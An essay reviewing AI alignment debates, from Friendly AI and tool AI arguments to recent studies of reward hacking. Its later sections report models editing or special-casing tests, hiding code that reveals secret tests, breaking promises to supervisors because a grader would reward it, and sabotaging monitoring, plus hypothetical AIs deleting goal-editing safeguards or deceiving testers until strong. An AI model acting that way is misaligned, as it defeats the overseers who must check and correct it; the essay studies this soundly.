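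Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair in 2010 and had some effect. The forum draft that quotes him was an attempt to write the argument out, and Bostrom did so at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Goertzel's objection to the first premise is also good, and Thorstad made a similar one in 2026 about systems trained on human text. But Hibbard's critics would also describe the happiness detector as having "goals that look Friendly". Without mentioning random minds, the draft's title claims that concepts are difficult, so builders who try to install a good goal are likely to install something else.

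Goertzel also thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, though he was no surer of this than of its opposite. In the forum discussion of his post, one participant argued that a machine would have a selfish reason to care about people, because if it wiped out humanity it would permanently lose the gains from cooperation. Others replied that trading with a less productive partner is better than ignoring it, but not always better than replacing it. Suppose a person produces one unit of something a day, and the machine could use the same food, land and atoms to produce a hundred. The machine would gain more by taking the resources than by trading with the person. Human employers seldom face this choice, since they can't turn a slow worker into a fast one.

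Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Scientists would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He argued that delay also kills people, because advanced AI could cure diseases. He was more worried about malicious people using early systems than about a hard takeoff.

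Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky's reply to plans of this kind, from a discussion that included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to a project that was about to destroy the world and giving it some results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders needed to have worked with enough concern from the beginning.

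The two men disagreed mainly about timing. If early systems can't run out of control, people can learn more by experimenting with them than by writing theory in advance. But if a system can go from toddler-level intelligence to superintelligence before anyone understands it, the experiments themselves are dangerous. Goertzel's plan also has a weakness that doesn't depend on takeoff speed. It allows for a collective decision to pause, yet he says in the same post that the human race will never voluntarily halt technological progress.

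Muehlhauser and Goertzel also agreed on a good deal, including the view that humanity is on a risky course (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, 2012).

### A tool instead of an agent

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012. His second objection, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, but it only shows him a route, which he can ignore.

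*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the machine finds two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would only show it to the user, who would reject it.

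This remedy for the gap doesn't require anyone to state human values correctly. The values stay in the user's head, and the user applies them at the last step. If it worked, most of the problem of choosing a supergoal would go away.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a powerful tool would need much of the same work. "Show the user the consequences" is simple in English, but a plan may have billions of consequences, so the machine needs a rule for ranking possible explanations. Each explanation affects the person who reads it, so choosing one is a kind of action. If the rule favours accurate predictions, the machine may choose reports that make themselves come true. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself in despair, and the disease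 is gone at no cost. If the rule favours good outcomes, the machine may tell the user something false because believing it leads to a good result.

Many answers would also be too complicated to check. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. They then have to trust the tool or give up the cure.

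Karnofsky expected software to develop as tools anyway, because most programs make suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that most code doesn't make suggestions to people. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve the orders. Companies remove human approval when it is more trouble than it is worth.

The reply shows that a tool isn't automatically safe. It doesn't show that a tool is no safer than an agent, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that. He wrote that he hadn't made much progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. In the example about suffering, human approval helps a great deal because anyone can see what is wrong with the first plan. It helps less as plans become harder to understand.

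Yudkowsky was right about the commercial pressure. In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code (GiveWell, 2011). The last line reports the best action to the user, and a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by making that line execute the action instead. By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents that write and run code, operate computers and work for hours on a task with little supervision. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously.

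In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine one rational mind pursuing its own utility, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He instead described superhuman ability as a collection of services that people call on for particular tasks. No single system would then have an open-ended goal, unless someone found it profitable to combine the services into one that did.

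### Philosophers on the word and the aim

*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a 2011 essay by Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman in The New Atlantis, attacks the aim of Friendly AI itself. They use an informal definition from Yudkowsky, in which a friendly AI does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death or bodily alteration, or violating anyone's personal environment. They observe that this nearly matches Asimov's first two laws, except that the robot is supposed to want to follow them.

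Keiper and Schulman imagined a robot babysitter asked by a child for a bowl of ice cream. Ice cream doesn't cause involuntary pain, so it seems the robot should say yes. But the robot knows that sugar and fat carry risks, and that too little fat is also bad for children. If the child simply starts eating, the robot must decide whether to intervene and how much force to use. In a harder case, a man is about to shoot someone, and an armed robot can stop him only by shooting him. Whatever the robot does, somebody suffers one of the forbidden harms. Keiper and Schulman concluded that more computing power won't resolve such dilemmas, because people disagree about how to value the outcomes as well as how to predict them. They argued that guaranteeing ethical behaviour would require somebody to "solve all of ethics" first. Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?* makes the same criticism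 more bluntly, describing the researchers as trying to redo moral philosophy from scratch and get it right this time.

These cases show that no short list of forbidden harms is adequate, as Yudkowsky had argued in his story about the burning building. They are a weaker objection to the rest of his programme. Parents leave their children with babysitters who have not solved ethics or nutrition, because they want reasonable judgement and a phone call when something is unclear. Coherent extrapolated volition had other problems, but it was also an attempt to avoid the task that Keiper and Schulman said the programmers had set themselves.

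They also objected to the word "friendly", claiming that a being without longings much like ours "cannot be our friend". That may well be true, but the capital F in "Friendly AI" was meant to show that the term didn't refer to friendship in the ordinary sense.

In *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, Boyles and Joaquin (2020) respond to Muehlhauser and Bostrom's argument that humanity will survive superintelligent AI only if people make sure it is human-friendly. Boyles and Joaquin expect that such machines, if they ever arrive, won't be all that friendly. Muehlhauser and Bostrom could accept this as a forecast of what happens if nobody solves the problem. It is an objection to trying only if one also claims that no amount of work would change the result, and anyone who could show that would have a strong reason not to build the machines.

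Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson took the word "friendly" literally. In a 2021 paper on friendly AI, they started from Aristotle's three kinds of friendship, which rest on mutual admiration, pleasure or advantage. Real friendship needs feeling on both sides, and they accepted that near-future machines can't supply it. But a machine could imitate friendships of pleasure and advantage well enough to offer what they called "as-if friendship". They recommended this because they thought the submissive machines of the time were bad for their users, who might get used to giving orders to an artificial slave and start treating other people the same way.

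Their concern is what machines do to human character, and it applies even to a very limited assistant. Whether friendlier manners would help is an empirical question, since a child who knows that a machine has no feelings may learn to mistreat it even if it replies warmly. Yudkowsky's subject is different. An AI could show every outward sign of as-if friendship and still turn the solar system into a calculator, while a traffic controller could be Friendly in his sense without ever talking to anyone.

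### Recent academic criticism

Newer academic critics mostly question whether there is a single right target for a machine to find, rather than objecting to the word "friendly". Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues argued in 2025 that much work on alignment assumes that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. Coherent extrapolated volition is a clear example of such work. Leibo and his colleagues think that disagreement is permanent and that societies function anyway, through local norms and institutions that let people live together. They conclude that an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting, and that the communities that use it should be able to change its rules.

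*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, published in *Philosophical Studies*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, and that an AI should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A medical assistant would aim to be a good medical assistant, without trying to work out humanity's ideal wishes.

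These proposals suit present systems better than extrapolated volition does, since a company can write standards for an assistant now. But they don't remove the gap between stated and intended goals, because the standards for a medical assistant are another stated goal, and a capable system could satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. Local norms also depend on people being able to enforce them, and Yudkowsky worried about a machine that could overpower any institution that tried to enforce them.

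Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that last assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by limiting what they allow it to do. They prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of failure over a plan that depends on getting one machine's values right. They depart furthest from Friendly AI of all the critics here, because they reject both the idea of a single decisive machine and the plan to perfect it. Their alternative requires companies and governments to keep withholding power from systems that would be more profitable with it, a problem Karnofsky's tools also faced.

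## Do present systems know what is meant, and do they act on it?

Most of the machines in these arguments were imaginary, but since about 2023 researchers have been able to test whether real ones can tell what people mean by an order, and whether they then do what was meant.

Few people now dispute that current language models can identify what people mean. A model can explain, for example, why nobody should rescue an old woman from a fire by blowing up the building. People still argue about whether this ability should have changed the minds of those who gave the early warnings. The evidence on whether models act on what people mean is newer and harder to interpret, because a model can do the wrong thing for several different reasons.

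### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should have made Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares more optimistic. His claim was about what they called value identification, the task of supplying a function that rates how good any outcome is. This is separate from knowing human values, and he accepted that none of the three had ever expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of those.

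A machine could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when somebody asks. Barnett's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. MIRI's writers said that people would need a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and also a way to make a machine pursue what the function rates highly.
2. They expected both tasks to be hard, and gave the complexity of human values as the main reason why the function would be.
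3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and anyone can read its answers.
4. The function is therefore easier to get than they expected, even if nobody knows how to make a machine pursue it.
5. They should therefore think that the whole problem is somewhat easier than they used to.

Barnett anticipated the reply that a superintelligence would need far better judgement than an ordinary person's. He thought this replaced the original standard with a harder one, because *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had described the missing information as the judgements the user would make, all of which are already in the user's brain.

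A year later, Barnett regretted some careless wording and restated his point with less emphasis on MIRI. He wrote that many people who worried about AI around 2015 expected designers to give a machine an exact goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models instead usually do what their users mean.

### How MIRI's writers replied

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that since 1996 he had not expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting values into a machine's preferences as well as its predictions. The complexity of those values mattered, in his view, because complicated values are harder to get into a machine's preferences when nobody can put them there directly.

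Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to become so good at language so early. But he asked how, concretely, this would help people control a superintelligence, and thought that a few useful research ideas would not solve a major part of the problem. Soares had long said that most of the difficulty lay in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal. He also doubted that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas could supply a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit.

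One participant compared Barnett's function to a short program that rings a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good, which nobody would say solved the problem. Another replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas designers can build a language model into the planner. This is an advantage, since the model could check every step. But if the planner searches for whatever the model rates most highly, the model plays the same role as Hibbard's happiness detector, and the planner may find cases that the model rates wrongly.

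### What the early texts say

The early texts support Yudkowsky on the main point. In the first of his 2001 dialogues, the AI understands the programmer's complaint but has no reason to care about it. In 2006 he told Hibbard that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a person. The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, states that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them.

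But the same agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and recommends learning them from data instead. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". The following year he gave a talk about the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's goal for the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. These passages treat the content of the goal as a problem in its own right, as Barnett said.

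Yudkowsky praised somebody's 2010 remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If he believed it, he expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became unstoppable, too late for their makers to use that understanding. Bensinger's 2013 argument about the seed program depended on the same order of events. Language understanding has come earlier than that, and a reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that people in these circles really had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023 about whether anyone could safely get a usable approximation of human values out of a machine.

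So Barnett was right that an expected difficulty had shrunk, and Yudkowsky was right that it had never been the only one. They could agree on this and still disagree about the outlook, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good outcome needs both an adequate description of human values, with a probability of 0.5, and a machine that pursues it, with a probability of 0.1 given the description. The chance of getting both is 0.05. If language models raise the first probability to 0.9, that chance rises to 0.09. It has nearly doubled, as Barnett could point out, but failure is still more than 90 per cent likely, as Yudkowsky could reply.

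Yudkowsky thought modern AI had made the second figure worse, because nobody can read a neural network's goals from its code. He also argued that the most useful values to give a machine, such as a willingness to be corrected, aren't ordinary human values and so are missing from its training text. A commenter objected that people write about these ideas, and a model can learn a concept from people who discuss it but don't live by it.

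Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Vojta Kovarik, who mostly sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but he thought the question was whether powerful systems would still do so in unfamiliar situations and under much heavier optimisation. Researchers can test a small part of this by giving a model a task in which the stated and intended goals conflict.

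### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Programmers check their code with unit tests, short programs that run the code on examples and compare the results with the right answers. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code, but a model can pass in a way nobody wanted, for instance by deleting the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by defeating the purpose of the task.

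Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. In the main experiments, they told each model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to shape its code around one. A model could pass only by disobeying, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

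The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. When they altered a single expected answer in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks based on SWE-bench, which involves repairs to large software projects. It cheated on 2.9 per cent of tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything. Some code tracked how often a test had called it so that it could give two different answers to the same question.

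On the short problems, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. Zhong and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, tests that contradicted each other. When told to follow the written description and pass all the tests, both models cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. Removing the instruction to pass the tests hardly helped. With the strictest instructions, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

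Strict wording helped much less on the large software projects, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent. In the main experiments, a model that failed got feedback and had to keep submitting. Letting it end the task by asking for human help instead worked better than strict wording, and cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, improved much less.

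Much of this cheating therefore came from the situation. Models usually cheated when they had to keep trying at an impossible task, but usually handed the task back when they were allowed to. This is encouraging for people who design the settings where AI agents work, since they can provide that option. It is less reassuring about the models' goals, because the models had clear written instructions in both cases and followed them far more often when obeying was easy.

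### When cheating spoils the measurement

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, surveyed later results for MIRI, an organisation with a long-standing position in the argument, though the survey includes findings that don't suit it. It reprints figures from a June 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showing how the rate of reward hacking changed with the instructions:

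| What METR added to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests about twenty attempts per wording. If so, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two attempts. But the pattern differs from the one on the short ImpossibleBench problems. An instruction that appealed directly to the designer's intention did no good, perhaps because it didn't name a forbidden act or offer the model an alternative.

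A year later, cheating had become common enough to ruin one of METR's measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts cheating as failure.

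Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester discards those four attempts. METR (2026) had the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
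|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR cautioned that the prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

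Ordinary users see some of this too. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce looked for agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work in real coding sessions. It found high rates of both, and judged nearly 2 per cent of sessions severe. In other cases it isn't obvious that the model has done anything wrong, because a tester would call looking up the answer cheating but an employer might be pleased with it. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming tasks and judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful ones.

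Loosemore expected the gap between stated and intended goals to narrow as machines became more intelligent, but the evidence is mixed. More capable models generally hacked more in Cursor's study and in ImpossibleBench, though OpenAI's models were an exception in the first and Anthropic's in the second. SpecBench found less hacking in more capable models. Rogero is more confident that hacking methods have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

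### A wrong motive, an unclear order or a habit

People draw different conclusions from the same cheating rate because they explain it differently. One explanation is that nobody made the priorities clear. A programmer who asks for code that passes the tests wants both working code and passing tests, and a model that achieves only one may have guessed wrong about which mattered more. Kunvar Thaman, who built another test of reward hacking, found that models gave an explicit reason in 72 per cent of hacking episodes and often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

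Cheating could also be a habit left over from training. Rogero describes a harmless example. OpenAI wanted to give its model a "nerdy" personality, and its reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company used the resulting answers to train further models, which began to mention goblins in all sorts of answers. Training explains this habit without assuming that the models had any goal involving goblins. Similarly, a model may have learned to write code that recognises tests because such code scored well in training.

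Or the model may have a motive that its makers didn't intend, such as getting a good score from its grader, the program that judges its answers during training. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | If someone clarifies the order | If the model's belief about the grader changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear order | Cheating nearly stops | Little changes |
| Habit | Cheating continues | Little changes |
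| Aim of pleasing the grader | Cheating stops only if the model thinks the grader will enforce the order | Behaviour follows the new belief |

The results so far fit more than one explanation. GPT-5's fall to 1 per cent on short problems looks like the result of clarifying an unclear instruction. But a model that optimises for its grader's approval might also treat strict wording as a sign of what the grader would reward. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader.

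### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI models do what they expect a grader to reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, couldn't simply tell a model what its grader preferred, because it might not believe them or might recognise a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice.

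They therefore made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy first had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to complete a coding task that tempted it to use that tool.

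A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership should keep its promise after reading the first set of documents and break it after reading the second. A model that followed the grader should do the opposite, and one acting out of habit should behave much the same in both cases.

The researchers tested versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points while training it for ability, without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the grader supposedly wanted the task finished and 24 per cent when it supposedly wanted honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it read any documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as when the grader supposedly wanted the task finished, which suggests that it already behaved as though finishing was what counted.

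The model sometimes wrote down what it was doing. In one transcript, the late version reasons that the grader will run the tests, describes its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and goes ahead. Højmark and colleagues chose their transcripts to illustrate the point, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action neatly. Still, this transcript is a very clear case of a system that knows what is meant and does something else.

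They found a similar pattern in a second test of honesty, in which the model could falsify reports, and in trivial matters such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across fourteen coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and over European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others, its behaviour changed much less during training, which makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. But the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main tests, and the researchers don't know why.

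Models varied considerably in how closely they followed their supposed grader. On one coding preference, a version of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift was 15 points after it had learned to reward hack, compared with 2 before.

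Neither an unclear order nor a fixed habit explains the promise-breaking well. But following the grader could be a habit flexible enough to adjust to new information, and then the difference between a habit and a motive would matter little in practice. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The versions of o3 were unfinished, so these rates don't describe any product that OpenAI released.

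These results leave Barnett's restated claim mostly intact, since the late version of o3 did not misread its English instructions the way the broom in *Fantasia* did. But the scores given in training also indicate what to do, and when they conflicted with the English instructions, the unfinished model usually followed the scores.

### Changing what a model learns from reward

If training can cause the problem, different training might reduce it. Rogero describes Anthropic's finding that a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

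Anthropic had more success with a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still hack the tests and get the reward, but its instructions now allow this. It is therefore less likely to learn that ignoring what people want leads to reward. The method has known gaps, and researchers don't fully understand why it works. Anthropic recommends it as one safeguard among several.

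If training with the same reward can lead a model either to follow permissive instructions or to disregard instructions, as this result indicates, the reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns to want.

### Does training install the goal it rewards?

Yudkowsky and Soares had made this claim in much stronger terms in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals, they argued. They grow the system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they don't know what is going on inside it. In outline, the argument is:

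1. Training selects a system for how it behaves during training.
2. Many different inner drives would produce the same behaviour there.
3. Which of these drives the system ends up with depends on details that its makers neither understand nor control.
4. A superintelligence would have options that never arose in training, and different drives would then lead to very different results.
5. Hardly any of these results would leave room for people.

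Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for eating food that gave them energy. We ended up with a taste for sweetness and invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have been unlikely to predict this.

The first two steps are sound, as small systems have already shown. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that developers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, because the coin was usually there. Inoculation prompting gives some support to the third step, since it shows that a detail of the training set-up can change what a system learns. It also counts against the claim that developers have no control, because Anthropic used that detail to get a better result.

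The o3 experiment doesn't fully support either side. As the book predicts, training did not give the model the goal its developers intended. But the model moved towards pleasing the grader, which is less remote from its training than sucralose is from energy. Several researchers had predicted this because a model that pleases the grader scores well almost everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that sucralose appeared only once people had the technology to make it, and that a superintelligence might likewise discover strange ways of satisfying a drive that looks ordinary today.

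Critics of the comparison with evolution point out that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, notice a bad drive and train it again. This is a strong reply wherever a bad drive shows in behaviour. It is weaker for a model that aims for a high score from its grader, because such a model does what the developers want whenever it expects them to check, so they find nothing to correct. Thorstad's reply that training on human text makes some goals far likelier than others also applies here, though it leaves open how an AI will weigh human values against its score.

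*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies differently, accepting that an AI's drives may be strange but denying that this must be fatal. It argues that safety depends mostly on an AI's readiness to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour. Such an AI wouldn't have to want the same future as people do or think in human concepts. It would only need to refuse every dangerous opportunity it actually met. The essay admits that this leaves some standard worries unanswered.

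This is the best reply to the fifth step, because it replaces a very small target with a larger one. A person with peculiar tastes can still be relied on not to steal. But the refusal has to hold when breaking the rule would be advantageous, and the late version of o3 broke promises in most cases when it believed that its grader preferred a finished task. OpenAI had not yet given that version safety training, which might make a model follow such rules more reliably.

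### Results that would favour each side

Repeating the experiment with the invented documents on finished models would be informative. If their behaviour hardly changed with their beliefs about the grader, even as later models became more capable, that would be good evidence that ordinary training can give a model the goal its developers intend. Barnett could then claim progress on motives as well as on knowledge. If their behaviour still changed greatly with those beliefs after safety training, Yudkowsky and Soares would have much better evidence than they had when they wrote their book.

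A low cheating rate wouldn't settle whether a model follows its instructions or its grader, because a model that follows its grader will also avoid cheating if it predicts the grader will punish it. Stronger evidence would be a model that kept to its instructions even when it predicted that cheating would score better and nobody would check.

If unclear instructions explain cheating, then strict wording and an easy way to opt out of the task should bring it close to zero on long and difficult tasks, for models from every developer. So far this has happened on short problems with GPT-5, while o3 still cheated a third of the time. If a model kept cheating under these conditions regardless of what it believed about the grader, habit would be the better explanation.

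The book's third step would look doubtful if researchers could correctly predict which drives a training method would produce in models not yet trained. It would look stronger if capable models kept acquiring aims that served neither their developers nor their graders. The goblins were something like this, though OpenAI could trace them to a reward it had set itself.

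## Do such failures show while they are still harmless?

Developers can retrain a model that cheats, but only if they notice the cheating in time. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected the makers of an AI to see many small failures before a catastrophic one. By his 2008 chapter, he thought that an AI could work well while it was weak and fail once it was too strong for anyone to correct. Careful testing and repair may be enough if his earlier view is right, but if the later view is right, a lack of failures in the laboratory is weak evidence of safety.

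### The case for early warnings

In 2001, Yudkowsky was mainly thinking of what he called non-malicious mistakes, in which an AI fails by its own standards because it has a fact wrong or hasn't looked far enough ahead. Suppose a Friendly AI drops a refrigerator out of a third-storey window without checking whether anyone is below. It didn't want to hurt anyone, so it will look for the source of the mistake and fix it. Yudkowsky called such mistakes "literally anti-catastrophic" because each one makes the next less likely. He also expected big mistakes to become rarer as the AI became more intelligent, and thought an AI would need intelligence to do much damage. An AI that somehow became powerful before it became intelligent could put off dangerous actions until its judgement caught up.

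He also expected programmers to meet about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged the AI's Friendliness, and several dozen obvious catastrophic failures of Friendliness before one that nobody noticed. He used "catastrophic failure" to mean that the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, which need not hurt anyone if the AI is still weak.

Suppose each mistake has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of corrupting the AI's goals, whatever happened before. The chance that the programmers see at least ten harmless mistakes before a corrupting one is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent.

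In Yudkowsky's "Nightmare Scenario", a young AI that is rewriting itself makes an innocent error that destroys its goal system, and the programmers miss it. The AI wasn't clever enough to catch the error, but it is already clever enough to hide the result. Yudkowsky used the scenario to work out what designers should do to prevent it, such as making it harder for one error to do so much damage.

### The case that a weak machine can't show the failure

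In the 2008 chapter, the machine that values smiles makes no mistake by its own standards, so it has nothing to correct. While it is weak, its makers see no small failures. By the time it can build molecular smiley faces, it is also clever enough to stop its makers from changing its goal.

The chapter argues that an AI's abilities could jump suddenly, and compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by adding layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. If that number is 0.9994, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its starting size after ten thousand rounds. If it is 1.0006, the reaction grows to about four hundred times its starting size. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, but the reaction could sustain itself only after the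 fifty-seventh layer.

Fermi had calculated beforehand that this would happen between layers 56 and 57. His team had a warning because they combined measurements with a theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

The two arguments make different assumptions about where dangerous errors come from. In 2001, Yudkowsky assumed that dangerous errors were much like harmless ones, only rarer, so programmers would learn about them by watching the harmless ones. In 2008, he thought a dangerous error could be in the goal from the start and show only when the machine had new options.

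*Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, explains the difference with two barrels. You can use draws from one barrel to predict later draws from the same barrel, but you can use them to predict draws from a second barrel only if the two are alike. If an AI passes 300 independent tests, its makers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time in situations like those tests. The calculation doesn't cover situations that arise only when the AI is stronger.

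The entry also states the problem more formally. In simplified notation, let *V* be what people really value, with zero for never running the AI, and let *U* be what the AI pursues. Let *best(S)* be the plan that scores highest on *U* among the plans *S* available to a weak AI, and *best(L)* the highest-scoring plan among the larger set *L* available to a strong one. The failure occurs when

*E[V(best(S))] > 0 but E[V(best(L))] < 0*

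The AI's goal is the same in both cases; it just has more plans to choose from. Having more plans can also defeat a safeguard. Suppose programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The code works throughout development, but a more advanced version of the AI finds that the code can only hinder its current goals, so it deletes the code.

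### An AI that knows when people are watching

The philosopher John Danaher set out what he called the safety test objection, that rigorously testing an AI in a constrained environment before release should ensure that it is friendly. Yudkowsky replied with a story about a stranger who promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. On Tuesday, the stranger hands over a five-dollar bill every time somebody asks. Both an altruist and a con man would do that, so the bills are no evidence either way, and if the odds that he was honest were 4 to 1 before the first bill, they are still 4 to 1 after the hundredth.

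Danaher worried that on this view no amount of evidence could rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky agreed that short-term behaviour could not, but thought people could look for other kinds of evidence. For example, they might record an AI's thoughts from the beginning and catch its first intention to hide them.

Danaher later compared the fear of a deceptive AI to the religious argument that smallpox and malaria might secretly serve a good purpose. *Context disaster* answers that a con man has an obvious reason to offer a warm handshake, whereas nobody can see what good malaria would do.

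The story of the con man assumes that he is skilled. A clumsy con man would sometimes keep a bill or leave his plans where others could find them. If AI systems try to deceive people before they are good at it, their failed attempts will warn people of more skilled deception to come, much as Yudkowsky expected in 2001. His later argument is strongest if a system doesn't try to deceive people until it can do so well.

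### The coin at the end of the level

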